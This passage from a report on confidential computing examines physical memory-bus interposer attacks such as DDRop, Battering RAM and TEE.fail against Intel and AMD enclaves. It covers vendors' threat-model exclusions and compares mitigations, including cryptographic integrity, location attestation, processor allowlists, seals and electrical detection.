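Any of these changes requires new hardware. Intel or AMD could add an integrity tree to its own processors without help from other companies. SecDDR keeps the existing memory protocol largely intact, but it requires work from both memory makers and processor makers, and neither group gains much until the other has finished. Memory makers would have to add the circuits, give each ECC chip a private key and issue certificates, and processor makers would have to build matching memory controllers.

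Memory standards have so far focused on accidental errors. TweakTown lists three additions in LPDDR6, a standard for low-power memory: a "programmable link protection scheme", on-chip error correction, and parity checks for commands and addresses. None of these involves a secret key, so an interposer can compute the correct parity for a false command. It can also trigger a parity error deliberately, as DDRop does.

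## Do vendors promise protection against interposers, and what can operators do?

Intel and AMD do not promise that their server processors can withstand an interposer on the memory bus. NVIDIA aims to stop interposers on both PCIe and memory wires, but it leaves processor makers to protect main memory. Software and firmware updates cannot fix the weakness in current processors, so operators and customers have to limit who can touch a server, or at least check where it is.

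### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA promise

AMD responded to Battering RAM on 30 September 2025 and to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Both times, it said that physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's published threat model, so it "does not plan to provide mitigations". Intel took the same position on the same dates, writing in its TEE.fail notice that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement".

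Intel's April 2026 technical paper describes a cold boot attack, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what the memory chips still hold. The encryption is better suited to this narrower physical threat.

SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that Intel also suggested TME-MK, available on some Xeon processors, as additional protection against Battering RAM. Using multiple keys would not by itself reveal an alias. Cryptographic integrity could help in some cases, but its tag would probably not have stopped Battering RAM's published attack on SGX, which replays valid ciphertext under the enclaves' shared key.

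The DDRop team informed Intel and AMD before publishing its attack in September 2026. Both companies already excluded such attacks from the protection they promise, and Intel had listed the missing replay protection five months earlier.

A vendor may fix an attack even if its threat model excludes it. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed an attack that requires physical access and could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but had already released new firmware for its EPYC 7003 to 9005 processors, starting in November 2025, as "defense-in-depth". AMD probably fixed this attack because it can update the security processor's firmware, whereas it can't change the memory encryption hardware in a finished chip.

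In its August 2025 white paper, NVIDIA goes further than either processor maker by aiming to stop data replay as well as basic physical attacks. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but does not define where these begin. It is therefore unclear whether the exclusion covers DDRop, whose device took specialists to develop but is cheap and quick to install.

NVIDIA lists defeating interposers on both PCIe and the memory bus as a goal. On PCIe, its own encryption supports that goal. For main memory, Nertney and Mandakolathur rely on "facilities provided by the CPU vendors", but those vendors exclude interposer attacks from the protection they promise. No company therefore promises customers that an interposer on the memory bus will fail.

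### The dispute over physical access

Researchers object that the exclusion removes much of the protection customers think they are buying. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes secure enclaves as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A cloud provider runs the chip and has physical access to it. Schneier concludes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

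Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an effort by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, to protect users' data "even from a 'super user' with direct access to the memory". A customer could reasonably take that to include someone with a device on the memory bus.

Vendors argue that data centers already control physical access. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and separate management networks. Chuang and colleagues, who carried out TEE.fail, accept that Intel and AMD designed their server products for data centers and expected the operator to provide physical security. They object to how people use these products. Many blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine in any location if it passes attestation, so the machine may be in the attacker's own home.

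In a comment on Schneier's post, Rob Stubbs argues that a processor can hardly protect a whole system from every physical threat. That would take anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, which are specialized devices for storing keys. Stubbs sees the main benefits of a TEE as protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of which code is running.

Both sides describe the same hardware accurately. Confidential computing makes it much harder for an administrator with software access, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, to read a customer's data. It does not protect as well against a company that physically opens its own server. Intel and AMD state this limit in technical documents, but a customer who has heard only that the cloud provider cannot see their data would not expect it.

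*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out four months before TEE.fail that users have to trust the place where a machine is kept, because attestation gives no details about its surroundings.

### Who the attacker is

A hospital that rents a server from an operator it distrusts is in the weakest position, because the operator controls the building, the hypervisor and the BIOS, which is all that TEE.fail and DDRop require. The hospital is better off buying an AI service from a small company that rents machines from a large cloud provider. The small company's staff cannot reach the hardware, so the hospital has to trust the cloud provider but not the small company.

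**A cloud operator that fears its own staff** can give physical access and control of the host software to different employees. These attacks need both, so an attacker would have to recruit a second person or break into the software as well.

An AI developer that owns its servers may fear tampering during delivery, but it controls the host software once the machines arrive. To carry out DDRop, an attacker who planted an interposer on the way would also have to compromise that software or the BIOS.

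The developer also faces the risk of an attack before delivery, which an inspection would miss. An attacker could run the server with their own software, use an interposer to extract its attestation key, and then remove the device. After delivery, the attacker could still forge reports that appear to come from the server. Sakurai suggests that organizations reset such platform data when they install a machine, for instance with Intel's SGX Factory Reset.

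### What each available measure can do

| Measure | Attacker it can stop | What the user must trust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic integrity | Someone using an interposer to alter another customer's running virtual machine | Intel's processor | Intel's design documents and the DDRop team's analysis |
| Proof of location or owner | Someone passing off a machine elsewhere as one in a guarded facility | The organizations that vouch for the machine | A sound argument and speed tests, but no trial against attackers |
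| List of allowed processors | Someone using any machine that is not on the list | Whoever checked the listed machines | The same argument, with a shorter list |
| Inspection | Someone who has left a visible device in the server | The inspectors | No measured detection rate |
| Sealed chassis | Someone who needs to open the case unnoticed | The seals and the people who check them | Use in other secure devices |
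| Electrical detection | Someone who adds a circuit after the first measurement | The sensor and its first measurement | A few laboratory studies |

### Choosing cryptographic integrity

Operators of Intel servers can turn on this mode where the processor and memory support it. It is the only measure here that still helps once an interposer is working. It would block DDRop's debug-mode attack but not its forged launch measurement, and it does not protect against a passive tap.

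An attacker can still interrupt service by altering data. If the TDX module reads a line that fails the check, the processor shuts down the protected mode in which TDX runs. That tradeoff is reasonable for a hospital that prefers an outage to a leak, but a single interposer could affect every confidential virtual machine on the server.

### Proving where a machine is

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposal, lets an organization vouch for the machines it manages. It uses the unique identifier in each processor:

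1. The organization reads the identifier from evidence that the processor's manufacturer has signed.
2. It puts the identifier in a certificate, signs the certificate with its own key and publishes it.
3. A customer checks the server's normal attestation report, then compares the identifier there with the one in the certificate.

An attacker with a server in a garage can copy the certificate, but the identifiers won't match. The check works even if the attacker has extracted the garage server's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the server's identifier.

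A key stolen from a server inside the guarded facility would defeat the check, because reports forged with it would carry an approved identifier wherever the attacker produced them. The organization can revoke its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD, but it has to discover the theft first.

Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, including through the supply chain. TEE Anchor therefore suits a hospital that trusts a cloud provider but distrusts a small company renting from it. It does not help a cloud operator find a dishonest technician, and it would not reveal an interposer that a government had compelled the operator to install.

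Verification took only about 5 milliseconds longer on both TDX and SGX, and registering a machine took 6 to 7 milliseconds. Sakurai tested Arm's version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. These tests show that the check is fast enough for customers to use, but they didn't measure how well the facility keeps intruders out.

Proof of Cloud, run by an alliance of independent organizations, spreads the trust more widely. Its members jointly manage a signed registry that links processor identifiers to physical locations, and nobody can quietly delete or rewrite an entry. According to Sakurai, whose design is an alternative to it, registration can involve these steps:

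- Members visit the machine and witness where it is.
- They use radio tags that show signs of tampering.
- They collect cryptographic evidence of the machine's location.
- A majority votes to add the machine.

This is slower and more expensive than a certificate from one company, but a dishonest member cannot approve a machine alone. The visit establishes where the machine was on that day, but it cannot rule out an interposer that a technician installs a week later.

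Part of that evidence comes from Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines a statement from the chip maker with one from the data center operator. *Mind the Gap*, a post from the Ethereum research group Flashbots, presents DCEA as a way to extend attestation to trusted data center hardware. DCEA links the confidential virtual machine to a TPM, which signs statements about the computer. Sakurai cites signing times of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one. The customer must also trust the TPM, and researchers have extracted keys from some TPMs without physical access.

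The processor makers have their own versions. AMD can give a registered cloud provider a key for signing attestation reports, so that customers can see which provider a report came from. The key appears to be available only to cloud providers.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are open to other owners too. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Intel has begun to release software for creating endorsements, but the first version only extracts the machine's identifiers, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's community forum.

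Intel's scheme addresses physical attacks only indirectly, by identifying an owner whom the customer can decide to trust, although Flashbots writes that it "specifically addresses physical attacks". Neither company's scheme detects a device on the wires.

### Allowing only listed processors

A customer can list individual processors and refuse to send secrets to any others, rather than accept every machine that a cloud provider vouches for. Chuang and colleagues describe this as the more restrictive option and report that several blockchain services were introducing both such lists and location checks.

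The method suits an AI developer with its own data center. Staff can record each processor's identifier when they install the server, and the company's key server can then release the decryption key for a model's weights only to those processors. If someone forges a report with a key from a second-hand server, the request fails because that server's processor was never recorded.

A short list also limits the damage from a single theft, because the developer can remove one processor and keep the rest running. But the list has to change whenever a technician replaces a processor, and an attacker who can add an entry does not need to forge anything. The developer should therefore protect the list as carefully as the keys.

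### Inspection and sealed cases

A slowed memory bus does not reveal DDRop, so an operator has to look for the device itself. Someone who opens the case may see an extra board between a memory module and its socket, but a large operator would have to check thousands of servers and repeat the check after every technician's visit.

Visual inspection is less useful against tampering during delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that an attacker could swap in modified memory modules during transit, and a device built into a module might look like an ordinary part. A developer could reduce this risk by buying modules separately and installing them itself, but it would then have to trust a different supplier.

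Seals help identify which servers to inspect. A numbered seal shows that someone has opened the case, if somebody checks the number against a reliable record. It works best for an operator worried about its staff or a developer receiving a shipment. A remote customer gains little, because a dishonest operator can break the seal, install the interposer and apply a new seal.

A hardware security module offers stronger protection because it can erase its keys when someone opens it. An AI server is harder to enclose because it needs a lot of cooling and technicians regularly replace its parts. Soldered memory would make an interposer harder to install, but a reader of Schneier's post pointed out that a remote customer has no reasonable way to confirm that a server has it.

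Chip makers are adding tamper resistance to some products, but not necessarily where an interposer would sit. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. The article features Versal Gen 2, a line of adaptable chips separate from AMD's EPYC server processors. The protection could hinder someone probing the chip, but it would not cover the wires between a processor and a memory module.

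### Electrical detection of added circuits

Adding a circuit to a wire slightly changes how signals travel along it. A detector can measure the memory bus when the server is known to be clean and look for changes later. Other detectors use radio waves inside the case, because the waves follow different paths when someone moves or adds a component. Either kind could monitor a server continuously, while an inspector sees it only occasionally.

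The first measurement has to come from a clean machine. If an attacker planted the interposer during delivery, that measurement would include it, and the detector would not flag it later. A manufacturer could avoid this by measuring each server at the factory and sending the result to the buyer separately. Heat, vibration and replacement parts can also alter the readings, which complicates the comparison. A detector that raises a false alarm on one server in a thousand every day would give the operator of 100,000 servers a hundred false alarms a day.

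The few published studies do not establish that these methods would reliably find a small, full-speed device like DDRop in a working AI server. An imperfect detector could still be useful, alongside locks and cameras, to an operator worried about insiders. A customer who distrusts the operator would need readings from a sensor that the operator cannot control or replace, signed in a way the customer can check. Standard attestation reports do not include such readings.
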